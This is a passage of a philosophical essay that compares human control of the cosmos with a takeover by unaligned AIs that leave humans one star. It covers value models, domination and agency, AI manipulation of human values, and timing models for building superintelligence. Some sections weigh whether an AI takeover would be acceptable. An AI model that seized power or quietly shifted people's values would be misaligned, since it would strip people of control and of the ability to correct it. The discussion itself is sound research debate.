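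Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, supported Greenblatt with a simple model. He assumed that there are a million possible sets of values and that humans hold a thousand of them, including his own. If human control gives each of the thousand equal weight, Shah's values get a thousandth of the influence. An unaligned AI holds some number *S* of the million, chosen at random. Shah's values have an *S*/1,000,000 chance of being among them and would then get 1/*S* of the influence, so on average they get a millionth. Judged by Shah's values, *A* is therefore a thousandth of *H*, a loss of 99.9%.

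This result depends on drawing the AI's values from the whole million. If training on human writing has a probability *p* of giving the AI values from the humans' thousand instead, *A* is about *pH*. Barnett in effect argues that *p* is high. He also asked whether Shah was equally worried about future humans, since utilitarianism hardly existed as a movement 500 years ago and could disappear again. Shah was somewhat worried, but expected to have more in common with future humans than with unaligned AIs.

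### Good successors

Paul Christiano holds a view between these. In a passage that Barnett quotes and disagrees with, Christiano warns against thinking of AIs as humanity's children, who will spread through space and make their own strange kind of art. He finds it just as realistic to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through space and maximising its own strange kind of profit.

Christiano also worries that people will confuse whether an AI deserves kind treatment with whether it would do anything worthwhile with a galaxy. A conscious AI might deserve kind treatment even if it wanted to do nothing worthwhile, so people can care about its welfare without approving of whatever it chooses to do. The confusion could get worse once companies can build AIs that are better than people at seeming human.

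But he does think some unaligned AIs would be good successors. By this he means that he would rather give them the universe than take a gamble with a 90% chance of aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If extinction is worth nothing, an AI passes this test when *A* is above 0.9*H*.

Christiano's example is a civilisation that evolves inside a simulation of Earth. Its creators check that it would be generous to a civilisation it simulated itself, and then hand it the real world. If every civilisation in the universe did this, they would all swap homes. Christiano sees no reason why minds that arose much as ours did should do worse with the galaxies than we would, and doubts it would matter if their planets were 10% smaller. He admits that the scheme is hopelessly impractical. Real AIs learn from human writing without going through anything like human evolution, so the example shows only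 that *A* could be close to *H* for some possible AIs.

When pressed for a number, he guessed that unaligned AIs pursuing their own goals would recover about 25% of the value lost by building them, though more thought might move this to zero or above 90%. If they recovered 25%, the one-star future would lose about 75% of the value of human control, which is a catastrophe under the 50% threshold but not under the 90% one.

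The philosopher Derek Shiller goes much further in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). He argues that if we could create artificial beings with much better lives than ours, we should arrange our own extinction so that they could use the planet's resources. But extinction would be unnecessary with a whole universe available, because leaving humans one star would reduce what the AIs could achieve by only a few parts in 10²¹, even if *A* were far above *H*.

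*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, explains how digital minds might have better lives than people. They could think faster, need fewer resources, and perhaps feel pleasures beyond the human range. If wellbeing is all that matters, this is a good reason to think that digital minds would be a better use of a galaxy than biological humans. It is a weaker reason to prefer AI control, because humans could create these minds too. *A* would be higher than *H* only if AIs were more willing than humans to create them.

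### Empty or miserable galaxies

Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to create almost nothing of value. *Losing the Future*, a page on the website for their book, describes a region of space ten thousand light years in radius where machines harvest the energy of every star and nobody is happy about it.

They think that pleasure and pain are just one way to steer a mind, and probably not the most efficient. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997, chose its moves by estimating its chances of winning. The ability to enjoy a good move wouldn't have improved its play. Some kinds of deep thought might require consciousness, but an AI that wanted as many tiny titanium cubes as possible wouldn't need to spend most of its matter on deep thought. An AI that started out conscious might even remove its consciousness if it served no purpose. So they expect consciousness to be common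 only if the AIs want it for its own sake. They guess that the chance of this is well below 50%, and that the chance of AIs caring about happy experiences in particular is lower still.

That guess alone doesn't make *A* close to zero. If there were a 30% chance that AIs would fill the universe with minds as happy as those humans would create, *A* would be at least 30% of *H*, as long as the other outcomes weren't bad. But Yudkowsky and Soares also think AIs could value happiness and still waste the galaxies. They would consider it a tragedy if AIs filled space with copies of the smallest brain that can feel the greatest pleasure, because nobody there would have friends, learn anything or do anything new.

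A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter, might consider the same galaxies better than anything humans would build. So people who agree completely about what the AIs would do can still disagree about whether *A* is near zero or above *H*.

*A* could also be negative. A participant in the discussion of Christiano's essay argued that pain may be a simple way to make an agent avoid damage, since evolution has used something like it in many kinds of animals. A superintelligence that didn't care about suffering might give pain to vast numbers of worker AIs for the same reason. Humans evolved empathy because they had to live with one another, but a superintelligence with no equals wouldn't need it. A reader of Barnett's essay thought that clever minds could probably do without pain, because they can foresee damage, but that fear and stress might still be useful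 to them. The reader also expected AIs to spend much more time producing things than consuming them, in which case their working conditions would largely determine *A*.

Human control might not prevent this. People now slaughter more than 70 billion land animals a year in factory farms, and they might treat digital workers no better. Bradley and Saad (2025) argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that if we create AIs that deserve moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both mistreating them and losing control of them. If humans kept their galaxies by owning billions of unhappy AIs, *H* could also be negative.

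### Humans might waste the galaxies too

MacAskill's series *Better Futures* argues that humanity could survive, stay in charge and still lose most of the value it could have had. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), which he wrote with Fin Moorhouse, calls a future mostly great if it achieves at least half the value of the best feasible one. The best feasible future is at about the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go.

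Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion happy people live in freedom and peace, with very little suffering. It resembles the one-star future, except that humans are in charge. They argue that even this utopia could fall far short of the best possible future. It might be too small, or its people might mistreat digital minds, misunderstand what makes a life good, or ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural, and they might not notice that anything was missing.

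A simple model treats the value of a future as the product of several factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With *N* factors, the average future is worth 2^(−*N*), or about 0.03 when there are five. In the five-factor case, a future better than 75% of the others is worth 0.034, and one better than 99.9% is worth about 0.48.

In this model, AIs with nearly human values could still do much worse than humans. If they did 80% as well as humans on each of five factors, *A* would be about a third of *H* (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If one of the factors was consciousness and the AIs had none, *A* would be zero even if they matched humans on the other four.

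Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue that a few uses of resources are probably far better than the rest. In one survey they cite, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Minds very different from ours might have much better experiences. If value grows in proportion to resources, a mostly great future would therefore have to use most of the reachable universe in almost exactly the right way.

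The loss formula doesn't apply to views on which value has an upper limit. On those views, one comfortable star may come close to the limit, but the AIs could still ruin the future. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a view that adds up good and bad things separately, with a limit on each. If one good star gets halfway to the upper limit, one equally bad star gets halfway to the lower limit. One miserable star out of 10²² would then keep the future from being mostly great.

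Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), also by Moorhouse and MacAskill, asks whether people might reach a great future by aiming for it. With superintelligent advisers, everyone could think about ethics far more carefully than anyone has so far. But people agree now partly because nearly every moral view favours health and wealth, and their views could diverge as they reflect further. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to two people who start walking from the same place. The two are still close together after ten metres, but could be very far apart after a hundred miles. Many people might also ignore the conclusions they would reach on reflection. Billionaires can easily afford to act on their principles, but they give away only about 6% of what their wealth could earn in a year.

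They are more hopeful about trade between people with different values. People who want a common-sense utopia could take the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to total utilitarians, and both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. People who care about bliss and people who care about wisdom could create minds that have both. But trade helps much less when two groups each want as much of the universe as possible for different purposes. Trade also lets people make threats, for example to create suffering unless someone who cares about it meets their demands. Carrying out such threats could destroy much of the value of the future, even if it used only a small fraction of resources.

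MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, below 1% of what it could be. He now puts it at 5–10%. If we take this as a rough figure for *H*, the loss is small as a share of the best feasible future, but not necessarily as a share of what humans would have achieved. For example, if *H* is 7% of the value of the best feasible future and *A* is 1%, an AI takeover loses 6% of that value, but 86% of *H*.

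Moral reflection could raise *A* as well, bringing it close to *H*, if humans, aliens and AIs would all reach the same moral conclusions and act on them. But if only beings who started out with similar values would agree, humans might converge with one another while AIs reached different conclusions. Trade would do little for humans who had already lost power. AI factions could still trade with one another, but perhaps none of them would want what humans want.

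*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that the multiplication model leaves out futures of negative value. With zero as the lowest possible score, the model makes relying on the AIs look safer than it is. The paper also points out that if hundreds of factors mattered, the average future would be worth almost nothing compared with the best, which would make the argument even stronger than MacAskill suggests.

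In *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, an online discussion from April 2026, Moorhouse said that he and MacAskill had left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, not because they considered them very unlikely. He also warned that scoring futures against the best one can make them sound bleaker than they are. A future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best could still contain far more joy than all of history so far, and so could the one-star future, even if *A* is zero.

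Another participant agreed that the best futures are a narrow target but asked why anyone should aim at it, since Moorhouse and MacAskill expect to miss. They suggested it might be better to keep improving institutions and settle for a very good future. MacAskill's proposal is fairly close to this. According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, he wants to reach a temporary state, called viatopia, from which society can guide itself towards a near-best future. Humans who controlled most of the universe might manage that even if they started with mistaken values, but in the one-star future only the AIs could correct the course.

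### What sparing humans says about the AIs

A commenter on Nesov's essay expected that AIs that spared humans would do good elsewhere. The commenter argued that if the AIs leave the solar system to humans, they must think this is the best use of its matter, so their values can't be completely alien.

How much humans' survival should reassure us depends on how often AIs with bad or empty plans for the universe would also spare them. Suppose there is initially a 20% chance that the AIs would use the galaxies well, and that such AIs spare humans 95% of the time. Humans' survival should then raise our estimate to 83% if other AIs spare humans only 5% of the time, but only to 28% if they do so 60% of the time.

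The second case seems more realistic, since sparing humans takes so few resources. The AIs might do it as part of a trade with aliens, or because they suspected they were in a simulation, and neither motive would affect what they did in other galaxies. They might also object to killing existing people but have no wish to create new, happy ones. Humans protect giant pandas while running factory farms, so concern for one species can go together with terrible treatment of others.

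A slight concern for wellbeing in general would help, but perhaps not much. If the AIs devoted a millionth of their resources to the kinds of lives humans would want to create, those lives would have 400 trillion times as much matter as the humans around their one star, but the future would still lose 99.9999% of the value it would have had under human control. Christiano makes a similar point about AIs whose goals partly overlap with ours. Even if an AI wants something that happens to be conscious, we shouldn't expect much value from it, because nobody is trying to make those experiences good.

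An AI's slight concern for others could do more to prevent suffering. If a worker AI that feels no pain is almost as efficient as one that does, even an AI that cares very little would choose the painless one. So humans' survival is better evidence that *A* isn't horribly negative than that it is close to *H*. Even that inference assumes the AIs spared humans out of a concern that extends to other minds.

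### Dying out and being replaced

People fear AI replacing humanity partly because they imagine everyone dying. Philosophers who study extinction separate the process of dying out from the state of being gone. Some think extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths involved, so it wouldn't be bad if everyone freely decided not to have children. Others think humanity's absence would be a further loss, because there would be no more human happiness and nobody to finish our science, look after our art or remember the dead.

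If an asteroid killed everyone, there might be no civilisation afterwards. Barnett argues that a superintelligence that killed everyone would probably replace our civilisation with its own, and that people who apply Bostrom's argument about astronomical waste to AI overlook this difference.

| What could go wrong | Everyone dies, nothing follows | Everyone dies, AIs take over | Humans keep one star |
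|---|---|---|---|
| People suffer and die early | yes | yes | not necessarily |
| Human culture and memory end | yes | yes, unless AIs preserve them | no |
| Other galaxies lack good lives | yes | depends on *A* | depends on *A* |

People who object only to the process of dying out would not object to the one-star future if nobody died in the takeover. Those who want humanity's projects and memories to continue would also get most of what they want. Some philosophers value humans as the only beings known to act for moral reasons, and such beings would still exist around one star. If the AIs also acted for moral reasons, there would be many more such beings. The remaining objection is the loss of good lives elsewhere, which is as large as if the AIs had killed everyone, except for the lives around the humans' star.

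### Prejudice or attachment?

Someone might accept that *A* equals *H* and still want the galaxies to go to humanity's descendants. Barnett calls the wish to preserve the human species for its own sake speciesist, because it favours some beings over others purely because of their species. He thinks this is a decent reason to reject that wish.

Shah and Greenblatt prefer human control for a reason that doesn't require favouring humans in this way. They think humans are more likely to do what they consider good, and they could change their minds if they learned more about AIs. But human values may not deserve so much trust. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad say it is far from obvious that we should align AIs with human preferences, and point out that some humans are sociopaths and sadists.

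In the April 2026 discussion, Moorhouse contrasted a "humanity forever" view with a "worthy successor" view, which he associates with the writer Dan Faggella. On the first, a great future has to remain recognisably human in its values, and a future run by AI successors may seem empty even if nothing in it is morally offensive. On the second, a great future has to be radically different from humanity today. People who hold the "worthy successor" view can welcome the one-star future if the AIs are good enough, while those who hold the "humanity forever" view may not. But the "humanity forever" view also has a problem with human descendants, who could be very strange after a million years of redesigning themselves.

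To test whether someone is attached to human values or to human ancestry, we can imagine that the AIs' galaxies contain exactly the lives that humanity's descendants would have lived, with the same friendships, art and jokes. The only difference is that the people there belong to the AIs' civilisation. Anyone who still sees a great loss must care about ancestry or membership itself.

The loss formula shows how strong that attachment has to be. Suppose someone gives each unit of resources in human hands an extra value *b*, just because the beings there belong to humanity's future. When *A* equals *H* and humans have one star, the fraction lost is almost exactly *b*/(*H* + *b*). For the loss to reach 50%, *b* must be at least as large as *H*, so this person must value a life in humanity's future at least twice as much as an equally good AI life. For the loss to reach 90%, they must value it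 at least ten times as much.

Parents often care more than twice as much about their own child as about a stranger's, and few people call that prejudice. But parents don't usually think the world is only half as good when the happy child is someone else's.

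## Whether powerlessness is itself a harm

Even if the AIs filled their galaxies with wonderful lives, and humans were happy around their one star, some people would still object that humans no longer decided anything important. They would say that losing power is bad even for people who are otherwise well off, whether or not it causes suffering or prevents people from existing.

"Agency" can mean control over one's own life, such as where to live and how to spend the day. It can also mean a people's power to govern itself, its influence over the long-run future of civilisation, or its freedom to grow into minds as capable as the AIs. The one-star future removes some of these much more completely than others.

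| Kind of agency | Humans around one star | Humans who own every galaxy and rely on superintelligent AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Control over one's own life | could be nearly complete | could be nearly complete |
| Self-government | over their own laws, within limits the AIs set | over everything, if they can overrule their AIs |
| Influence over the long-run future | almost none | enormous, if they can overrule their AIs |
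| Freedom to grow | only as far as one star allows | far greater, but not unlimited for everyone |

Even if humanity owned the whole reachable universe, not everyone could become as powerful as the greatest possible mind. If such a mind used the 10¹⁴ stars of a large galaxy cluster, the reachable universe would have room for about four million such minds, or one for every 2,000 people now alive. But people who owned the galaxies could agree on a limit that applied to everyone, while people with only one star would have to accept a limit that the AIs did not share.

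### What disempowerment means

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes power *over* people, the ability to get them to do things they otherwise wouldn't, from power *to* do things. A basketball coach has power over the team, but the players agree to it and it helps them, so it doesn't disempower them. Bales calls power over people "domination" when it is illegitimate. He uses "incapacitation" for the loss of people's power to build good lives for themselves, and "disenfranchisement" for humanity's loss of influence over the shape of civilisation.

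Given these distinctions, there is a gap in the common argument that AIs will seek power because it helps with almost any goal, and that humans will therefore lose it. The power that helps with almost any goal is the power to do things, and one party can gain that without anyone else losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer becomes richer and more capable, and so do the patients. The argument must also show that the AIs would either gain power over humans or take something humans need.

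AIs might want power over humans to use their labour or to stop them from building rivals. Bales points out that these motives apply only in a "Goldilocks zone", where AIs are strong enough to overpower people but still weak enough to need or fear them. Even then, AIs might do better by trading with people. AIs that want resources could disempower humans outside that zone, but only if their goals are very broad. For example, a system that wants as much money as possible, forever, might have a use for a galaxy's resources, but one that only has to advise on a single share purchase within the next minute would not. Bales considers the evidence that AIs will have such broad goals speculative.

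He also describes a future very close to the one-star scenario, in which humans keep most of the Earth's resources while AIs build a civilisation across the Milky Way. These humans can still make good lives for themselves, so they are disenfranchised but not incapacitated. Whether the AIs also dominate them depends partly on why the humans survived. Humans might have weapons so destructive that taking the Earth isn't worth the risk, which would give them some power over the AIs. They would have no such power if they survived only because the AIs cared a little about human flourishing.

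Bales leaves open how bad disenfranchisement would be. He notes that once humans and AIs shared a civilisation, the AIs might justly have most of the influence if they mattered morally and greatly outnumbered humans. It wouldn't follow that we should create them, so someone could oppose building such AIs today and still think it would be wrong to take power from them later.

### Living well at someone else's pleasure

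In the republican tradition of political philosophy, people can be unfree even if nobody ever interferes with them. *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies this tradition to AI, quotes Philip Pettit's definition of domination, under which one person dominates another to the extent that they can interfere in the other's choices at will and with impunity. Pettit compares this to a rider who lets a horse go wherever it likes. The horse still isn't free, because the rider can pull on the reins at any moment.

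If Pettit is right, a benevolent superintelligence would dominate humans however well it treated them. It might grant their every request for a thousand years, but only because it chose to. Robert Sparrow, another philosopher, uses this reasoning to argue that even a friendly superintelligence would make humans its pets. Humans could not overthrow a superintelligence the way citizens can ultimately overthrow a government that stops listening to them.

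Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, tests the idea on a much more favourable arrangement than the one-star future. A superintelligence has a limited job, tries to do it properly, and needs regular reauthorisation from humans, who can also legally suspend or dissolve it. Rost concludes that it could still dominate them. Legislators can change a central bank's mandate because they understand roughly what the bank does and have the power to act. A legal right to overrule a superintelligence gives humans little control if they can't tell when to use it or can't make the AI comply. The usual republican remedy is to reform the institution, but no reform removes the difference in ability that causes the problem here.

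This makes the republican objection stronger but less relevant to the size of humanity's share. It applies to every future in which humans live alongside something far more capable, including one where they own all four billion galaxies and a friendly superintelligence manages them. Nesov's *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* assumes that any lasting future for humanity will be under superintelligent governance, whether or not AIs take over. In that case, humans could escape domination only by becoming comparable to the AIs or by somehow limiting the AIs' power.

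The AIs might limit their own power with an unbreakable commitment. If a superintelligence had made itself permanently unable to interfere with the humans' star, humans would no longer need its permission to live there. Sparrow doubts that something with such fixed limits on what it could want would be a genuine agent. Luck (2024) seems right to reply, in *Freedom, AI and God*, that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and nobody thinks this makes them less than agents.

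But an AI that had bound itself always to do what was best for humans would still be acting on its own judgement of what that was. It might stop people from climbing mountains, and they would have no appeal. A commitment to leave them alone, or to follow their collective instructions about their own star, would do much more for their freedom. People would also find it hard to confirm that the commitment was unbreakable. Pettit thinks free citizens can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery, which would be difficult with a machine whose promises nobody could check. Rost suggests that several superintelligences with different objectives might restrain one another, though humans would then depend on the balance between them.

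Even a perfect commitment of this kind would protect only life around the humans' star. It would end domination there but give humans no say over the other galaxies.

Luck also questions whether we should want complete freedom from domination. He imagines a humanity so corrupted by luxury that it sets out to destroy or subjugate every alien civilisation. A superintelligence that could never act against human interests would let this happen. Luck thinks a future with a superintelligence that could dominate humans, and would stop them, is plainly better. He adds that if being at the mercy of a friendly superintelligence is bad in itself, we should also hope that there is no God, however good, and no wise and gentle alien civilisation powerful enough to interfere with us.

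His argument shows that domination can be worth accepting, but not that it is harmless. It also doesn't justify the one-star future, because AIs could stop humans from attacking aliens without taking every other star. Luck also cites Anca Gheaus, who argues that children need their parents to have some power over them. But humans around one star would never outgrow the AIs' power over them, as children outgrow their parents'. Luck himself isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would deserve such power.

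### Can a decision still be yours?

A superintelligence might predict what you will do, or even run your mind on its own computers. Nesov argues in *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* that neither would take away your agency. Physics already determines everything your body does, yet you still make decisions, because your reasoning is part of the physical process that produces them. If an AI carried out the same reasoning on different hardware, the decision would still be yours.

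His earlier essay, *Superintelligence Can’t Solve the Problem of Deciding What You’ll Do*, compares this to a compiler, which turns a programmer's code into machine instructions. The compiler may rearrange the code for speed, but the original code still determines what the program does. Nesov also imagines a superintelligence showing you a formal proof that you will do something. If you would do the opposite after seeing such a proof, the superintelligence cannot show you a correct one.

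Readers of that essay objected that the AI wouldn't need to show you any proof. It could work out what you had to see and hear to choose what it wanted, and then arrange it. Similarly, someone who puts a kettle on a stove controls whether the water boils without directing each molecule. The main weakness in the comparison with physics is that a superintelligence could choose your circumstances to get a particular decision out of you, whereas the laws of physics don't.

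Nesov accepts that manipulation can destroy agency, so he needs a way to tell your real decisions from those that someone has engineered. He proposes considering all your hypothetical histories, which are the lives you might lead under every possible set of influences. He then discards those in which something rewrites your brain or a brilliant swindler takes over your thinking. The remaining histories include some without any superintelligence, and some in which your ability to think improves gently and you find better ways to work out what to believe. Your legitimate decisions are those you make across these remaining histories, taken together.

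Suppose a woman has to choose whether to give up her body and live as software. If she says yes in 95% of the acceptable histories, an AI that uploads her is probably respecting her wishes. If she says no in 95% of them but says yes in the actual world after a year of conversations with an AI whose goal was to get her to agree, the test would identify manipulation, even if she felt completely free.

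It is much less clear what to do if she says yes in half the histories. Perhaps she has no settled view, and her decision depends on whom she happens to meet. It is also hard to decide which histories to discard, since falling in love, joining a religion and studying philosophy can all change someone profoundly. Nesov would mostly let the person decide such questions within the histories, hoping that the answers turn out to be consistent. But there might be more than one consistent set of answers. If she joins a cult in some histories, she may endorse those histories as the legitimate ones, but in the histories where she never joined, she would reject them.

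It is also unclear how the test would treat ordinary help. A reader of Nesov's earlier essay pointed out that a superintelligence trying to help two single people meet could arrange for their cars to bump, much as a friend might seat them together at dinner. Almost nobody would say the friend had taken away the couple's agency. The AI's help is more worrying mainly because the AI might never fail and might intervene in every decision they make.

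The person being judged can't run the test either, because only a superintelligence could simulate so many lives. Humans would have to trust the AIs to do it honestly and act on the result. Nesov describes what respecting human decisions would consist of, but he says that a superintelligence may ignore humans. He also admits that many readers may find his account too strange, since a person could keep their agency in his sense while existing only in a superintelligence's imagination.

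If Nesov is right, humans in a permanently disempowered world could have full authority over their own lives, but only within the options available to them. For example, in every acceptable history, a person could be free to choose how to live but be limited to a single star.

### When AIs do what people ask

The AIs that served humans around their star might try to give them exactly what they asked for. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that this could still erode people's agency. A system that tries to satisfy people's intentions can succeed by giving them what they want or by changing what they want. Changing what they want may be easier, and a powerful system could find ways to do so even if no one designed it to.

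People could lose real influence over their lives while feeling as much in control as ever. According to a leading theory that Mitelut and colleagues describe, the brain predicts the result of an action, compares this with what happens, and produces a feeling of control when the two match. That feeling helps you tell whether you moved your arm or someone else moved it for you, but not where the wish to move it came from.

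In the paper's simple simulations, AI systems recommend actions to simulated people without lying to them or coercing them. Small random biases in the recommendations could still grow, and the people's values could change drastically even when the AI's influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. As a rough illustration, suppose that at each interaction other influences push someone's values one unit in a random direction, while an AI pushes them a hundredth of a unit, always in the same direction. After *n* interactions, the random pushes have typically moved the person's values by √*n* units and the AI has moved them by *n*/100. The two are equal after 10,000 interactions, or less than three years at ten a day, and after that the AI's influence is larger.

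Real influences don't cancel out so neatly. Friends, families and traditions also push people in consistent directions, and people push back when they notice. The simulations show that the problem is possible, but not how serious it would be. But humans in the one-star future might talk to the same AIs every day for thousands of years, so even a very weak bias could matter. Mitelut and colleagues suggest fixed limits on how much AIs can influence values. They also want AIs to protect people's future ability to choose as a separate aim, even when people ask for something that would reduce it. That could become paternalistic, since the AI would sometimes have to refuse a request in order to protect the person's freedom.

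They are also more worried than Nesov about prediction. They cite brain-scanning studies in which researchers predicted simple choices, such as which hand someone would use to press a button, better than chance several seconds before the movement. They suggest that AI might pre-empt human agency if it could predict people's actions with more than, say, 30% accuracy. That threshold seems unconvincing unless the task is much harder than predicting a choice between two options, where guessing is right half the time. Nesov's view is more plausible, because a wife who knows what her husband will order for dinner hasn't chosen it for him. Accurate prediction is dangerous mainly because it makes manipulation easier.

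### When nobody needs your help

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom considers a world where technology has solved every practical problem and human effort is no longer useful. The Independent quotes him as saying that even parents who insisted on looking after their own child could be "slightly harming" the child, because machines would do it better.

Bostrom offers five defences against the worry that such lives would be pointless. People could enhance their minds and discover new kinds of beauty. They could value some things because of who did them, as with a present made by hand for a friend. They could also take on artificial purposes, as climbers do when they try to reach the top of Everest even though nobody needs them to. He is fairly optimistic and thinks great pleasure and rich experience might make up for whatever meaning was lost.

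These defences would work about as well around one star as across the whole universe. Humans who owned every galaxy would also lack useful work if they had superintelligent AIs to do everything for them. So that is mostly a reason to worry about superintelligence, whoever controls the galaxies.

One important exception is making your own decisions. Nesov's earlier essay, written partly in response to Bostrom's interviews about the book, argues that nobody else can do this for you, however capable they are. If humanity held the reachable universe, it would have to decide what to do with it. AIs could offer advice and carry out the plan, but only humans could work out what humans wanted, and that might occupy them for millions of years. Humans living around one star would still have to decide how to live, but they would have lost what may be the largest task that needed them.

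### Most people are already powerless

Almost nobody today has a noticeable influence on the far future, and hardly anyone seems to suffer for it. This is the best reason to doubt that powerlessness is itself a harm. A nurse who has a good job and a happy family but no say over the next million years doesn't appear to be the victim of a catastrophe. If she kept all of that and gained a few centuries of healthy life, it would be odd to tell her that she had suffered a terrible loss.

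Powerlessness alone counts as a catastrophe at the 50% threshold only if a comfortable life without influence over the cosmos is worth less than half as much as an equally comfortable life with it. Few people would give up half their lives for a say in what happens in other galaxies. They may not have thought about it carefully, and they may fail to notice losses of control, as Mitelut and colleagues warn. But if people neither feel a loss nor mind it when they learn of it, anyone who calls it a harm needs to explain why.

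One reply is that humanity can lose something that no individual has. If everyone had an equal say, each person would have an eight-billionth of humanity's influence. Losing that share would hardly matter to any one person, but if everyone lost theirs, humanity would have no influence left. Similarly, abolishing elections changes a country even though taking away one citizen's vote rarely changes an election.

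However, people value elections largely because governments without them tend to treat people badly, and the AIs in this future treat humans well. Many people also value self-government for its own sake, but humans around one star could largely have that. They couldn't govern places where they don't live, though Norwegians aren't usually thought to be worse off because they can't govern Brazil. The comparison is imperfect because Brazil is inhabited, while the galaxies may have been empty when the AIs took them. The collective reply is therefore convincing about self-government but much less so about the rest of the universe, unless humanity already had a claim to it.

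Long lives make the loss more personal. The nurse has no influence over the world a million years from now, but she won't live to see it. Someone who lives that long will, and may come to want things that their star can't provide. A longer life also gives people more chances to gain influence. A person today has a few decades to persuade others, build something or learn how to govern, while someone with ten thousand years could do far more if the AIs would listen.

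The loss of the power to correct mistakes doesn't depend on what people want or how they feel about the loss. Suppose a self-governing society has a 10% chance each century of adopting a seriously bad arrangement, and a 50% chance each century of getting rid of it. In the long run, the society would live under such an arrangement about a sixth of the time. If nobody could ever get rid of such an arrangement, the society would have a 65% chance of being stuck with one after a thousand years, and a more than 99% chance after five thousand.

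AIs might make far fewer mistakes than humans. If their chance of imposing a bad arrangement were only one in a million each century, powerless humans would be better off than the self-governing society for the first 18 million years, even if the AIs never corrected anything. After that they would be worse off, and their star could support them for much longer than 18 million years. The AIs might also correct their mistakes, but only those they recognised. If they were wrong about what makes human lives go well, humans might be the only ones who could tell, and the AIs would not need to listen to them.

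## What the judgement means for the timing of superintelligence

If comfortable survival around one star would be a catastrophe, humanity has good reason to put off building superintelligence until it can keep much more of the cosmos. If that future would be fine, the case for a long delay is much weaker, and people who expect to die within a few decades have good reason to hurry.

### The case for waiting

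In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Nesov argues that most people who debate the speed of AI development think on the wrong timescale. Humanity would lose only about a five-millionth of the galaxies within reach by waiting a thousand years, but nearly all of them if it built superintelligence in the next ten years and the AIs left it a tiny share.

One objection to delaying superintelligence is that humanity might destroy itself while it waits. Nesov replies that humanity itself causes almost all the existential risks it faces over a thousand years. A world that could stop every company and government from building superintelligence could probably control those other dangers too.

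That is a good argument, but the other risks would still not be zero. Stopping the largest AI projects means watching big data centres, while preventing an engineered pandemic may mean watching thousands of small laboratories. The ability to coordinate could also fade, since the governments that agreed to the pause would be replaced many times, and each new government would have to still believe in it.

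### A simple comparison

Let *s* now stand for humanity's expected share of the cosmos if it builds superintelligence soon, with extinction counting as a share of zero. Waiting loses a fraction *d* of the cosmos and adds a risk *r* that Earth's civilisation never expands at all. If it does expand, waiting has raised humanity's expected share by *g*. If the AIs' galaxies are worth nothing, the total view favours waiting when

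(1 − *d*)(1 − *r*)(*s* + *g*) > *s*.

Suppose building superintelligence now gives humanity a 10% chance of keeping everything, a 65% chance of comfortable life around one star and a 25% chance of extinction, so *s* is 0.1. Waiting a thousand years raises the chance of keeping everything to 30%, so *g* is 0.2, but it also carries a 30% risk that humanity never expands. The left side is then 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21, so waiting roughly doubles humanity's expected share.

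The lost galaxies make almost no difference to this result. If we ignore them, waiting is better whenever *r* is below *g*/(*s* + *g*), which is two-thirds in the example. Over ten centuries, that threshold corresponds to a risk of about 10% per century. At 20% per century, one of the rates Thorstad considers, *r* would be 89% and humanity should build now.

Optimists about AI should accept much less risk from waiting. Someone who thinks humanity would keep 90% of the cosmos anyway, and that waiting would raise this to 95%, should wait only if *r* is below about 5%.

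### Why people now alive might choose differently

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when superintelligence should arrive if only existing people count. He compares building it to risky heart surgery rather than Russian roulette, because a patient who refuses the operation will die anyway, and about 170,000 people already die every day.

His simplest model assumes that the average person has 40 years left. If superintelligence cured ageing and kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, people could expect to live about 1,400 more years. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it still increases life expectancy when 1,400(1 − *x*) > 40, which holds for *x* up to about 97%.

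This calculation counts only deaths, so a person who lives for 1,400 years under AI rule counts as a success. Bostrom notes that the tolerable risk of *misaligned* superintelligence could therefore be even higher, plausibly 100%. If a takeover killed half of all people (Greenblatt's average estimate) and the AIs gave the survivors this medicine, people could still expect to live 700 years on average.

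The same example therefore gives opposite answers on the two views:

| | Build now | Wait a thousand years |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's expected share of the cosmos | 10% | 21% |
| Expected remaining life of someone alive today | 1,050 years | 40 years |

Even someone alive today who wants galaxies for themselves, to grow into a vast mind, would have no selfish reason to wait a thousand years, because they would be dead before humanity got the larger share. At most they should want a delay short enough to survive.

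Nesov suggests cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. If freezing gave someone an even chance of waking up in a safe future, waiting would offer them about 740 years instead of 40. He suspects that people who cite today's deaths as a reason to hurry don't take their own argument seriously, because so few of them sign up for cryonics. One reader answered that a revived copy might not be the same person, and frozen bodies might not survive upheaval. Bostrom thinks current methods may already preserve people well enough, but sees formidable social obstacles to their widespread use.

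### How long existing people should wait

Even for existing people, launching immediately isn't always best. In a second model, Bostrom lets safety research reduce the risk over time. Let *p* be the probability that launching today would kill everyone, and let λ be the continuous rate at which that risk falls. The yearly death rate is *m*₀ = 1/40 before launch and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 afterwards. The delay that gives people the longest expected lives is

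*t* = (1/λ) ln[*p*(*m*₀ + λ)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or zero if this is negative.

| Yearly fall in risk | *p* = 5% | *p* = 20% | *p* = 50% | *p* = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
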